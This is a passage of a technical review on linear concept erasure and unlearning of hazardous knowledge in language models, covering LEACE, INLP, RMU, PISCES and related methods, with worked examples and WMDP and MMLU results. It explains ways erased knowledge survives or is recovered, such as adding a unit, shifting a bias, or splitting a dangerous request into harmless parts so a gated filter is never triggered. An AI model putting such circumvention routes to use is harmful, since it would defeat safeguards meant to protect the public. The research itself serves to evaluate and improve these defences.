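How much work it takes to build a new circuit depends on how the old one failed. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied an easy case. They trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained each network to stop outputting one feature while keeping the compression step fixed. The suppressed output detected its feature with an AUROC of 0.505. Restoring one number, the constant added before the output's ReLU, raised this to 0.815, because the signal was still present but below the threshold at which the output responds.

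Changing the threshold doesn't repair the detector in the third example. After LEACE, *a′* + *b′* is 4/3 with one ingredient, 1 with both and 1/3 with neither. The dangerous case, with both ingredients, now scores between the other two, so no threshold can isolate it. As Samanta and colleagues put it, a bias "can expose a score, but cannot fix its ordering". LEACE has changed the order of the scores as well as stopped the detector from firing.

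Still, one new unit is enough. The smaller of two numbers can be written as

min(*a′*, *b′*) = *a′* − ReLU(*a′* − *b′*)

The ReLU unit responds when *a* is present without *b*, which is harmless to detect. If a later layer already has such a unit for an unrelated purpose, the conjunction becomes linearly readable again at that layer without any training. A linear probe would read it, and a later layer could learn to read it with a little fine-tuning, though the old circuits still would not. No eraser can prevent this while leaving both *a* and *b* fully readable, because together they determine the label.

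Anyone with the weights can add such a unit, but someone who can only prompt the model is limited to its existing circuits.

### Recomputation in later layers

A transformer layer applies nonlinear operations to its input and adds the result to the activation. The ingredients left by an eraser therefore pass into the next layer's nonlinear units and also continue alongside them. For the XOR example, a single unit that computes ReLU(*a* + *b*) outputs 2 on (1, 1) and 0 on the other three points. Since *a* and *b* are still available,

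*ab* = 2 ReLU(*a* + *b*) − *a* − *b* − 1

and the label that had no direction at one layer has one at the next. With three or more features multiplied together, the recombination would need more units, but the principle is the same.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show that the same arithmetic can hide an ordinary linear feature. They split the output of ReLU(*a* + *b*) into parts, one of which is proportional to

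*ab* / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

a compressed version of the product. If *a* and *b* are independent and symmetric around zero, this part is uncorrelated with either of them. A linear eraser aimed at *b* will therefore leave it in place, and a reader who also has *a* can use it to work out the sign of *b*. So conjunctive encoding isn't confined to knowledge that was a combination to begin with. Any ReLU layer can produce it from two plain features.

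A similar effect appeared in DINOv2, an image model, during training to classify birds photographed against land or water. After LEACE was applied at the ninth layer to erase the background, a newly trained linear probe at that layer detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect it again. The edit left the two backgrounds with the same mean activation, but their activations still varied in different directions. However, all the model's weights were still training, so the later layers could have learned to decode what remained.

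Frozen models are a better test of recomputation, because nothing in them can adapt to the edit. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used INLP to remove part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, then trained probes on the later layers. The later probes lost only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points of accuracy when the removal was in any of the first seven layers, but 16.57 to 46.39 points when it was in a higher layer. The result reversed when BERT had to guess a hidden word, where removing part of speech from the second layer left later probes with an accuracy of only 32.7% to 42.1%. This is likely because a visible word is strong evidence of its own part of speech, and hiding the word removes that evidence.

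*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, the source of the galaxy experiment described earlier, also reports a more direct result than the partial return of redshift. The erased property itself came back after a single attention step, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. A linear probe then explained 90.9% of the property's variation, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model. The eraser constrained only the average over tokens, and attention gives some tokens more weight than others, so information that cancelled in the plain average may have reappeared in a weighted one. This is a weaker kind of recombination than building a conjunction, but it took only one step in a frozen model.

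A recovery in the model's output is less informative than a recovery in a probe. When researchers delete one part of a model, other components often appear to compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute this to components that were already counteracting the deleted part. In four language models judging factual statements, 68 of the 81 directions they examined responded linearly to the strength of the intervention. A component that always counteracts a signal will do so less when the signal is weaker, which can look like repair even though no layer has recomputed anything. To show that erased information has returned, an experimenter has to read the label itself from a later layer.

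### Why erasing at every layer helps only partly

Concept scrubbing fits a new LEACE eraser at each layer to stop erased information from returning. It removes any direction that a layer creates for the label before the next layer can use it, but it can leave the features used to compute that direction. In the third example, suppose the layer after the first eraser computes *u* = ReLU(*a′* − *b′*), making the conjunction linear again. A second eraser equalizes the class means of *u*, but it doesn't change *a′* and *b′* because their class means are already equal. The next layer therefore receives the same *a′* and *b′* as the previous one did, and the smaller of the two still identifies every dangerous input.

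Scrubbing therefore blocks linear communication about the label between layers, but each layer can still form the combination internally and act on it. The procedure in *LEACE* edits the inputs to the layers and has no eraser after the last one, so a combination formed in the last layer reaches the output without being edited. A combination can also be spread over several tokens. If the activation for one word contains *a* and the activation for another contains *b*, neither contains the combination, so there is nothing to erase until attention brings them together.

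*LEACE* left open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to get around it by encoding concepts nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues found that a small network with one ReLU layer below the eraser and one above can do this. The task depended partly on a feature that they kept erasing as training continued. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it.

The outcome depended on how often the eraser was refitted. With 20 or more training steps between refits, the network rebuilt the feature along a new direction, and a fresh erasure cut accuracy to about 0.50. With ten or fewer steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variation, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%, and accuracy stayed at 0.80 even after a fresh erasure. Under frequent erasure, the network had learned to encode the feature in a nonlinear form that linear erasure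 couldn't remove. The experiment was run only once, in a toy network, so it shows that this workaround is possible but gives little evidence of how readily a large language model would find it.

### When linear erasure may be enough

Someone can accept all three examples and still recommend linear erasure, because the model's behavior is what matters in deployment, and information that none of its circuits use can't affect that behavior. If the model reads a dangerous combination of features along a single direction, deleting that direction may be enough, as long as nobody retrains the model or adds a new component that reads the combination another way.

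Fel and colleagues provide some support for this. When they removed the ReLU layer above the eraser, leaving only a linear output, a nonlinear probe could still explain 93% of the variation in the erased feature. But the network's accuracy fell to 0.50, because a linear output can't use a nonlinear code.

Evidence from a language model is similar. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased fine-grained part of speech from BERT without retraining it. Its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.12% to 70.96%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at 94.01%. BERT clearly relied on linearly encoded part of speech and could not fully make up for the loss. However, they followed the set-up of *Amnesic Probing*, in which the main edit comes after BERT's last layer, where almost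 no computation remains that could rebuild the information. *LEACE* reports that erasing part of speech from one BERT layer at a time has a mild effect on word prediction until layer 8 and the greatest effect at layer 11. Either the earlier layers' copy of the information matters less, or later layers rebuild it.

The case for linear erasure is therefore strongest near the output and weakest in the early layers, where the model has the most computation left. Freezing the weights is not enough to support it, because the astronomy model was frozen and the erased property was readable again one step later. A developer relying on this argument would have to train new linear probes for the specific hazardous combination at every layer after the edit, to check that the model's existing units don't rebuild it. The probes would have to cover inputs in which the user supplies one of the ingredients,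 because the rest of the combination is easiest to read then.

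## Evidence that language models hold information in nonlinear form

The small worked examples show that a combination of features can survive linear erasure, but not how often language models store information that way. Some evidence suggests that training gives useful combinations their own directions, which a linear eraser could find and delete, while other evidence suggests that it leaves them implicit in other features, in which case there may be nothing for the eraser to delete.

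### Why features are often linear

A network's architecture and training both favor storing features linearly. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the activation and applies a simple function to the result, so it can pick out a linear feature in one step. Other kinds of feature generally take more steps to decode. The output layer also favors linear features because it scores every token with a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues describe theoretical work showing that the usual training loss encourages linear structure in the activations that feed this last layer.

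Experiments have found many linear features in language models. Linear probes can read the sentiment of a film review from a model's activations, and the latitude and longitude of a place it mentions. In some cases the model clearly uses the feature as well. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote more about the bridge.

The theoretical results, however, cover only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an open problem. They also found that the term "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and that a large share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a linear tool. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that it holds for any particular feature.

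A linear probe can easily miss information, as in a case that Lee and colleagues describe. OthelloGPT is a small model trained on the moves of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time. When the researchers instead trained the probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers.

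OthelloGPT is a natural example of conjunctive encoding. A disc's colour is the XOR of whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black. Linear erasure of colour would remove only a weak signal, and anyone who knows whose turn it is could still work out the colour from the linear feature for whether the disc belongs to that player.

### How many features a layer can hold

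A language model needs far more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calculates how much they can overlap before linear probes become too inaccurate. Suppose a model has *m* features, at most *k* of which are active on any input, and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by a value between −1 and 1. A linear probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. If no two directions overlap by more than *ε*/*k*, these errors add up to less than *ε*.

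Random directions come close to meeting this condition. In *d* dimensions, two random directions overlap by more than *μ* with a probability of at most 2 exp(−*dμ*²/2). Setting *μ* = *ε*/*k* and requiring every pair of features to pass gives, approximately,

*d* ≈ 4*k*² ln(*m*) / *ε*²

The number of dimensions a layer needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features, so a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions and a linear probe can still read each one. This answers the objection to the linear representation hypothesis that models would run out of dimensions.

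The number of features active at once, *k*, is a tighter limit than the total number of features, *m*, because the dimensions needed for linear reading grow roughly with the square of *k*. The paper proves that no arrangement of directions can do much better. Linear reading needs at least (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, up to a constant factor, whereas nonlinear reading needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*). Adding a constant and a ReLU to the linear probe doesn't remove this difference.

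If a layer has 4,096 dimensions and a million features, and we allow an error of up to one half, the formula guarantees linear reading for only four active features. This is the worst case, in which all the errors add up, and in practice they would partly cancel. Still, a sentence presumably activates many more than four features, so a model could hold information that a nonlinear reader can recover exactly and a linear one only roughly. The result is purely mathematical, and how close real models come to the limit is unknown.

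The same formula applies to combinations of features. Giving every pair of features its own random direction raises the number of features from *m* to about *m*²/2, which only doubles the logarithm. But if ten features are active, 45 pairs are active too, and *k*² rises from 100 to 55², or 3,025. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows slowly with the number of possible combinations but quickly with the number that must be linearly readable at once.

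### Combinations that a linear probe can read

Networks can use fewer units by letting combinations share them. Newgas trained toy networks that did this, making 4,950 conjunctions readable from 1,000 ReLU units. Each unit gave every input bit either a small positive weight or a larger negative one. For any two bits, the units therefore fall into four groups, according to the weights they give those bits. The table gives each group's output for typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and an added constant of 0.05, ignoring the other bits.

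| Group of units | Neither bit on | Only first bit on | Only second bit on | Both bits on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Only first positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only second positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row adds the "both weights positive" and "both negative" groups, subtracts the other two and multiplies by four. The result is 1 only when both bits are on, so a linear probe can read the conjunction. Other active bits add noise, which the probe reduces by averaging over many units in each group. Newgas estimates that the variance of the remaining error grows with the square of the number of active bits and is inversely proportional to the number of units.

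This works only while few bits are on. When ten or more of the 100 bits were on, training tended to produce cruder solutions, especially in small layers. One of them added the two bits and scaled the sum, which isn't a conjunction.

The same four groups also make the XOR of the two bits readable. Adding the outputs of the "only first positive" and "only second positive" groups, subtracting twice the output of the "both negative" group and multiplying the result by 20/3 gives 1 when exactly one bit is on and 0 otherwise. Any function of the two bits is a weighted sum of the four groups' outputs. Nobody trained the network to compute XOR, but it is readable because the network computes the conjunctions.

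Linear probes can often read the XOR of two features from a language model's activations, even when the model has no obvious use for that combination. The XOR may still be useful. For example, whether a sentence is true depends on the claim it makes and on whether it contains the word "not", so a model that represents truth needs something like an XOR. Early layers might also compute many combinations because later layers could need any of them.

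XORs may instead be a side effect of computing anything nonlinear with many units. Newgas provides some support for this. When the first layer of the toy network kept its random starting weights and only the readout was trained, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared, so the units combined the bits without being trained to. Both explanations may be right, with useful combinations getting strong directions and accidental ones weak directions. In the table, reading the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large as reading a single bit, and larger weights amplify noise.

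Neither explanation can hold for every combination. With *n* features there are about 2ⁿ possible XORs, including those of three or more features. Forster's theorem, which limits how few dimensions can represent a pattern of plus and minus signs, implies that linear classifiers need at least about 2^(*n*/2) dimensions to read all of them exactly. A layer with 4,096 dimensions is therefore enough for 24 features at most, so most of the more complicated combinations in a language model have no direction of their own.

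A linear eraser can find a combination of features that has its own direction, but a nonlinear reader may still reconstruct the combination from the individual features, as in the earlier example with a third coordinate. XOR directions can also mislead probes. A probe trained only on texts that share some second feature can't distinguish the feature it is meant to read from the XOR of the two. If it relies on the XOR, its answers will be reversed on texts without the second feature.

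Erasers inherit the problem. Let *a* be +1 for texts with dangerous instructions and −1 for harmless ones, let *b* be +1 for English and −1 for other languages, and let the activation be (*a*, *b*, *s·ab*), where *s* is the strength of the XOR direction. Now fit LEACE on English texts alone. There the third coordinate equals *s·a*, so the class means differ along (1, 0, *s*) and LEACE deletes that direction. In other languages the difference runs along (1, 0, −*s*), which the edit removes only in part. If the noise is the same in every direction, the fraction of the difference that remains is

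2*s* / (1 + *s*²)

The eraser has no effect outside English when the XOR direction is as strong as the plain one. When the XOR direction is a fifth as strong, 38% of the difference remains, and a linear probe can detect it. Fitting the eraser on texts in many languages would fix this case, but to fix others, a developer would have to vary every feature that the model combines with the dangerous one.

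### Features on a circle

Some features need more than one dimension even though they aren't combinations of simpler ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that no rotation can split into parts that vary independently or never occur together. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and examined the shape the activations formed within each group. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle.

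Larger models also use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave models short problems, such as finding the day two days after Monday. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about weekdays and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They then moved the activation for the day in the prompt to a different day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

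A circle still lies in a plane, so a linear eraser may be able to remove it. If the label is the month itself, the twelve class means span the plane, and LEACE deletes it. LEACE can fail when the label groups the months differently. Suppose the label separates texts about June and December, the solstice months, from texts about March and September, the equinox months. On an ideal circle, June is opposite December and March is opposite September, so both classes average to the centre and LEACE changes nothing. A nonlinear probe can still separate the classes perfectly by measuring how far an activation lies from the centre, in either direction, along the diameter joining June and December.

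It isn't clear how common such features are. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 in how strongly they resisted being split. Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret, and couldn't say whether others are rare or their method missed them. The survey by Lee and colleagues adds spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and, in an older type of network, nested rings for a token's position in the text. Most of these features describe things with a natural order. Some technical knowledge, such as temperatures and quantities, also has a natural order, but most facts don't.

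### Nonlinear probes after linear erasure

The most direct test is to erase a concept from a language model's activations and train a new nonlinear probe on what remains. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) ran this test on 13 Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The paper focuses on an eraser that works against nonlinear probes, but they also tested LEACE and INLP for comparison. They credit this way of judging erasure to Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 work on removing demographic attributes from text.

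The three concepts were the gender of the person in a short biography, whether an answer was safe, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Testing each concept in 13 models gave 39 settings. In each setting, the researchers took activations from the model's middle layer for 12,000 examples. They fitted the eraser on 7,200 of these and kept 2,400 for the final test. The probe was a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its score was its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

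After LEACE, the probe beat the constant guess by more than 18 percentage points on average. It fell to within half a point of that guess in only 5 of the 39 settings. After INLP, the average was about 14 points, and the probe came within half a point in 7 or 8 settings, depending on how much damage to other information the researchers allowed. The comparison slightly favours INLP because they picked the INLP round that hid the concept best within that limit, while LEACE has only one result per setting.

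Errors in estimating the class means are unlikely to explain this leakage. The researchers trained the new probe on the same examples they used to fit the eraser, and erasure makes the class means exactly equal on those examples. The probe must therefore have learned from something other than a difference in means.

A variant of LEACE helps identify what that was. After LEACE equalizes the class means, the variant also deletes the two directions along which the classes differ most in variance. The edit is still affine. In the solstice and equinox example, these directions are the two diameters.

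| Concept | Always guessing the more common class | Nonlinear probe after LEACE | After LEACE and the variance step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

After LEACE, nearly everything the probe could still read about sycophancy came from differences in variance along two directions. Removing those differences left most of the remaining information about gender and about half of that about safety, so this information must be spread over more directions or take a more complicated form.

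Avitan and colleagues' description of sycophancy as already solved by linear methods is fair for the variant, and for INLP in most of the models, but not for LEACE alone. In Mistral 7B, the probe still detected sycophancy with 92.0% accuracy after LEACE, compared with 55.1% for guessing. In the same model, its accuracy was 85.1% for gender and 82.5% for safety.

The variance step can also delete harmless information when the label is a combination of features. In the XOR example, where the activation is (*a*, *b*) and the label is *ab*, the two classes differ most in variance along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions span the whole plane, so deleting them hides the label but also removes both harmless features, *a* and *b*.

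The leakage figures are probably too low. In Gemma 3 12B, the probe predicted gender no better than guessing after LEACE, but after the additional variance step, a new probe was right 60.6% of the time, against 53.9% for guessing. An edit can't add information about the label that the activations didn't already contain, so the first probe must have missed information that LEACE left behind. This was one of the five settings counted as successes for LEACE, and a larger probe or longer training might have found more leakage in the others too.

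Concepts weren't consistently easier or harder to erase from larger models. Among the Qwen models, the probe's accuracy on gender after LEACE rose from 70.9% with 0.5 billion parameters to 85.7% with 3 billion. It was about 70% in the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small compared with today's leading models, and the results cover only the middle layer, so they don't establish what happens in larger models or other layers.

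### From attributes to hazardous knowledge

Nonlinear leakage can occur without any combination of meaningful features. For example, two classes can differ in variance simply because one contains more varied texts. Showing that gender is encoded jointly with profession would require a test within a single profession, like the one He and colleagues ran on facial attributes. The benchmark for language models doesn't include such a test, so it shows that linear erasure leaves information behind but not how much of that information is conjunctive.

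Lee and colleagues require separate evidence that information is present in a model and that the model uses it. A probe can support the claim that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as moving a day's representation around its circle and checking whether the answer changes. The circles alone are not enough to show use, since GPT-2 has the same circles for days and months as Mistral 7B but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems.

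A nonlinear probe widens the gap because it may combine features itself. It can learn the XOR of two linear features even if the language model never computes it. The 18 points left after LEACE therefore measure what someone with access to the activations could find out, but are little evidence of what the edited model would write.

Another limitation is that none of the experiments described here tested how a model encodes hazardous facts. Their labels covered gender, safety and sycophancy, each of which can be described by a single yes or no. Hazardous knowledge consists of many separate facts, and a model may need several of them, spread over many tokens, to give a dangerous answer. The safety label only records whether someone judged an answer to be safe. A model could represent that judgment perfectly without knowing how to make a weapon, or know how to make one and represent the judgment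 badly.

The survey describes one result about ordinary facts that may be relevant. Researchers tried to predict the representation of a fact's object from that of its subject with a single affine map. For the capitals of countries, the map should turn the middle-layer activation for "France" into the final activation for "Paris". This worked for relations whose subject and object often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but failed for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the model had learned both relations well.

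If the pattern extends to hazardous knowledge, the facts that developers most want to remove may be among the least linearly encoded, because specialist facts about pathogens or explosives appear much less often in ordinary text than facts like the capital of France. This is a guess based on two models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and Lee and colleagues note that nobody has established whether frequency is the cause. An affine map between two activations also differs from a direction that marks a topic, so a model could easily have a clear linear feature for "this text is about pathogens" while storing the individual facts in a form that no linear map can capture.

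## Projection methods applied to hazardous knowledge

A linear eraser needs a label, but hazardous knowledge is a large body of facts that no single label covers. The developer has to choose a proxy label, and that choice determines what the edit removes.

### Choosing a label

The simplest label is the topic. If a developer labels each text by whether it is about virology, LEACE deletes one direction and with it the linear signal for that topic. The edit doesn't target particular facts about viruses, and it treats a vaccine textbook the same way as a weapons manual.

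In practice the label would come from two collections of text. For biology, Li and colleagues collected research papers that they had used to write WMDP questions. They used Wikipedia articles as the harmless collection because their unlearning method worked better when the two collections were clearly different. That difference would be a problem for LEACE, because research papers differ from Wikipedia articles in style as well as subject, and the deleted direction would mix the two. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that the original collections were hard to use, especially for biology, and describes using a language model to turn them into questions and answers.

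A narrower label would separate hazardous questions from harmless ones on the same topic. But the hazard often comes from a combination, such as an ordinary laboratory method applied to a dangerous organism, and equalizing the class means can leave that combination readable. Erasing this label could also make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests, since a model trained to refuse them presumably relies on a signal that they are dangerous.

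The third option is to label the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the label would be the letter A, B, C or D, and LEACE would delete at most three directions. The model probably uses these directions for questions on every subject, so the edit would also damage its performance on history quizzes, and it might still write out the hazardous answer in words. For open questions, the label would have to be the content of the fact, such as which protein a virus binds to. Each kind of fact would then need its own eraser, fitted on examples of every possible value, so the developer would have to list the facts in advance. To avoid this, Li and colleagues assumed no access to the WMDP questions during unlearning, because a useful method has to remove knowledge of a whole field using only a limited sample of it. Topic is therefore the most practical label, although it is the least closely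 tied to the facts.

### How erasing a topic can block an answer

Erasing the topic can still stop a model from answering. Let *t* be 1 for virology texts and 0 for others, and let *s* be 1 when a text names a particular virus and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes ReLU(*t* + *s* − 1.5), which is 0.5 when a virology text names the virus and 0 otherwise. When the unit is active, its output weights add a fact about the virus to the activation. If erasure sets *t* to 0 for every text, the unit is never active and never adds the fact.

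Suppose a tenth of all texts are about virology, a twentieth of those name the virus, and no other texts name it. LEACE sets *t* to its average, 0.1, for every text. It also lowers *s* from 1 to 0.955 in the texts that name the virus, because *s* is slightly correlated with the topic. The unit's input in those texts is now 0.1 + 0.955 − 1.5 = −0.445, so the unit doesn't activate and the model can't produce the fact.

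Erasing the topic doesn't change the output weights that hold the fact. Raising the unit's constant from −1.5 to −0.5 brings the fact back, but only for texts that name the virus. If the constant had been −0.5 originally, the name alone would have triggered the unit, and erasing the topic would not have blocked the fact. Whether topic erasure stops an answer therefore depends on how the model retrieves the fact, which a developer usually doesn't know.

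### RMU, the common baseline

No one appears to have published a test of LEACE or INLP on WMDP. The nearest evidence comes from methods that use projections in other ways. Most papers on these methods compare them with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in the published version of the WMDP paper.

RMU retrains part of the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Let *h*(*x*) be the retrained model's activation at a chosen layer, *h*₀(*x*) the original model's, *u* a random vector and *c* a number that sets its length. Training minimizes

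‖*h*(hazardous text) − *cu*‖² + *α*‖*h*(harmless text) − *h*₀(harmless text)‖²

The first term pushes the model's representations of hazardous text towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps its representations of harmless text where they were. The number *α* sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes only the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

A topic eraser gives virology text the same mean activation as other text, whereas RMU moves virology activations to a point that ordinary text doesn't reach, which should make the topic easier for a probe to detect. Under RMU, the model stops answering correctly because later layers receive noise in place of the activations they learned to use.

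Another version of the WMDP paper describes CUT, a method similar to RMU. CUT replaces RMU's random vector with the difference between the activations for two prompts, one telling the model that it is a novice in a subject such as penetration testing and the other that it is an expert. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, CUT reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Overall accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the losses were large in introductory virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous ones.

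### Projections that protect other knowledge

Despite its similar name, orthogonal null-space projection differs from INLP in using projection to protect knowledge rather than delete it. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) insert an adapter matrix *U* into several middle layers. *U* starts as the identity matrix, so at first it changes nothing. They then look for an update Δ*U* that disrupts activations on hazardous text but leaves those on harmless text nearly unchanged. This means Δ*U H* should be close to zero, where the columns of *H* are activations on harmless text.

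To meet it, they find the directions that harmless text hardly uses, which are the eigenvectors of *HH*ᵀ with eigenvalues below a small threshold *γ*. If *N* is the projection onto those directions, then

‖Δ*U N H*‖ ≤ √*γ* ‖Δ*U N*‖

so an update of the form Δ*U N* can move harmless activations only slightly. To choose the update, they first adjust each hazardous activation so that the model becomes more confident in its original answer. They then reverse the sign of the result and solve for the permitted update that brings the hazardous activations closest to these reversed targets, with a penalty on large updates.

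This protection limits what the method can remove, because the update acts only on the part of a hazardous activation that lies along directions harmless text hardly uses. When knowledge depends on a combination of features, that part may be zero. In the earlier two-dimensional conjunction, the harmless inputs include (1, 0) and (0, 1), which span the plane, so *N* is zero and no update is possible. If the conjunction has a third coordinate, that coordinate is zero for harmless inputs, and the adapter can move the dangerous activation anywhere without changing the harmless ones. The method can therefore work on a dangerous combination only if the model represents it along a direction that harmless text doesn't use.

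On Zephyr-7B, the adapters reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.49% to 37.00%, still well above chance, and lowered MMLU accuracy by 12 points. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the projection itself on a different benchmark, which consists of facts about fictional authors. Removing the projection caused the model to lose much more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep, without improving forgetting. The edit is confined to the adapters, so removing them restores the original model.

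*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* describes a related method that is also meant to spare shared knowledge. The method finds the directions common across texts and collapses them before calculating each update, so that the update targets only what is specific to the hazardous facts.

### Projections that aim the edit

In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used projections to give RMU a more precise target. They worked with Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and a sparse autoencoder that splits the model's third-layer activations into about 16,000 features. They ranked the features by how strongly each responded to cybersecurity text, then built one subspace from the directions of the most responsive features and another from those of the least responsive.

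Training then follows RMU with two changes. The first projects the random vector onto the least responsive subspace, so hazardous activations move towards directions that have little to do with cybersecurity. The second adds a penalty that discourages weight changes outside the most responsive subspace. WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell from 37.59% to 23.91%, compared with 27.13% for ordinary RMU, and the two methods reduced MMLU accuracy by similar amounts.

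The paper describes the two subspaces as orthogonal, but it builds them separately, and nothing in the construction guarantees that they are orthogonal. The subspaces are also broad: they come from 1,024 features, in a model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. LEACE would delete only one direction for a two-valued topic label.

In a cruder experiment from the same paper, closer to removing a topic direction, Wang, Li and colleagues pushed the model's activations a fixed distance against one feature that responds to terms about cyber threats. At the weaker of two settings, WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell to 29.94%, but MMLU also fell from 56.83% to 35.79%, and the score on a test of school mathematics fell from 43.75% to zero. At the stronger setting, MMLU fell to 25.07%, which is no better than guessing. The experiment is poor evidence of how LEACE would score, because LEACE makes the smallest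 change that equalizes the class means and would do far less damage. However, the experiment does show that a WMDP score can fall because the whole model has stopped working.

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, avoid this damage by editing only some inputs. A small separate model turns the user's text into a vector and compares it with clusters of hazardous text. If any cluster is similar enough, the method takes *p*, the average activation of the matching clusters, and removes the part that lies along *r*, the average activation on harmless text:

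*v* = *p* − (*p · r* / *r · r*) *r*

It then subtracts a multiple of *v* from the model's activation and restores the activation's original length, so the edit rotates the activation. On Zephyr-7B, WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

The small loss on MMLU depends on the gate that selects which inputs to steer. In a test on facts about fictional authors, applying one steering vector to every input reduced the smallest model's general usefulness score to zero. The gate also brings back the label problem, because it responds to the topic of the user's text. Someone who asks separately about each harmless ingredient of a dangerous combination may never trigger it. Turani and colleagues intend the method for models whose weights stay private, because the weights still contain the hazardous knowledge.

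### Editing directions in the weights

PISCES, which Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced, makes a permanent change. The nonlinear units in a layer each have a fixed output vector *vᵢ*, stored in the weights. If *aᵢ* is how strongly unit *i* responds to an input, the units together add

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + *a*₃*v*₃ + …

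to the activation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to split each *vᵢ* into features. They look for features that promote words connected with a concept, check them by hand, set them to negative values in the vectors where they are strong, and put the vectors back together. In the virology example, this would change the output weights that hold the fact, which LEACE leaves alone.

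PISCES was tested on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, using open questions instead of WMDP. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced accuracy on the erased concept to 7.7% of its original level and accuracy on similar subjects to 87.6%. RMU did almost as well, with 8.3% and 86.7%, though more of the knowledge came back after further training. The gap was wider on Gemma 2 2B, where PISCES left 14.3% of the original accuracy on the concept and RMU left 21.8%.

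PISCES can erase only what the autoencoder has captured as a feature. It did best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, which had none. This is discouraging because uranium is closer to hazardous knowledge than the sports are. A dangerous combination of ordinary facts may also lack its own feature, and erasing the features of the individual facts would remove knowledge that people need.

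The WMDP results are easier to compare side by side. Each cell gives percentage accuracy before and after the edit.

| Method | Reported by | Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space adapters | Wang, Liu and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 64.49 → 37.00 | 44.49 → 33.77 | 60.78 → 48.70 |
| RMU | Wang, Liu and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 64.49 → 40.85 | 44.49 → 30.43 | 60.78 → 42.40 |
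| Null-space adapters | Wang, Liu and colleagues | Yi-34B | 75.3 → 45.2 | 49.7 → 27.4 | 72.6 → 71.0 |
| RMU | Wang, Liu and colleagues | Yi-34B | 75.3 → 51.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Autoencoder subspaces | Wang, Li and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | not reported | 37.59 → 23.91 | 56.83 → 55.55 |
| RMU | Wang, Li and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | not reported | 37.59 → 27.13 | 56.83 → 56.00 |
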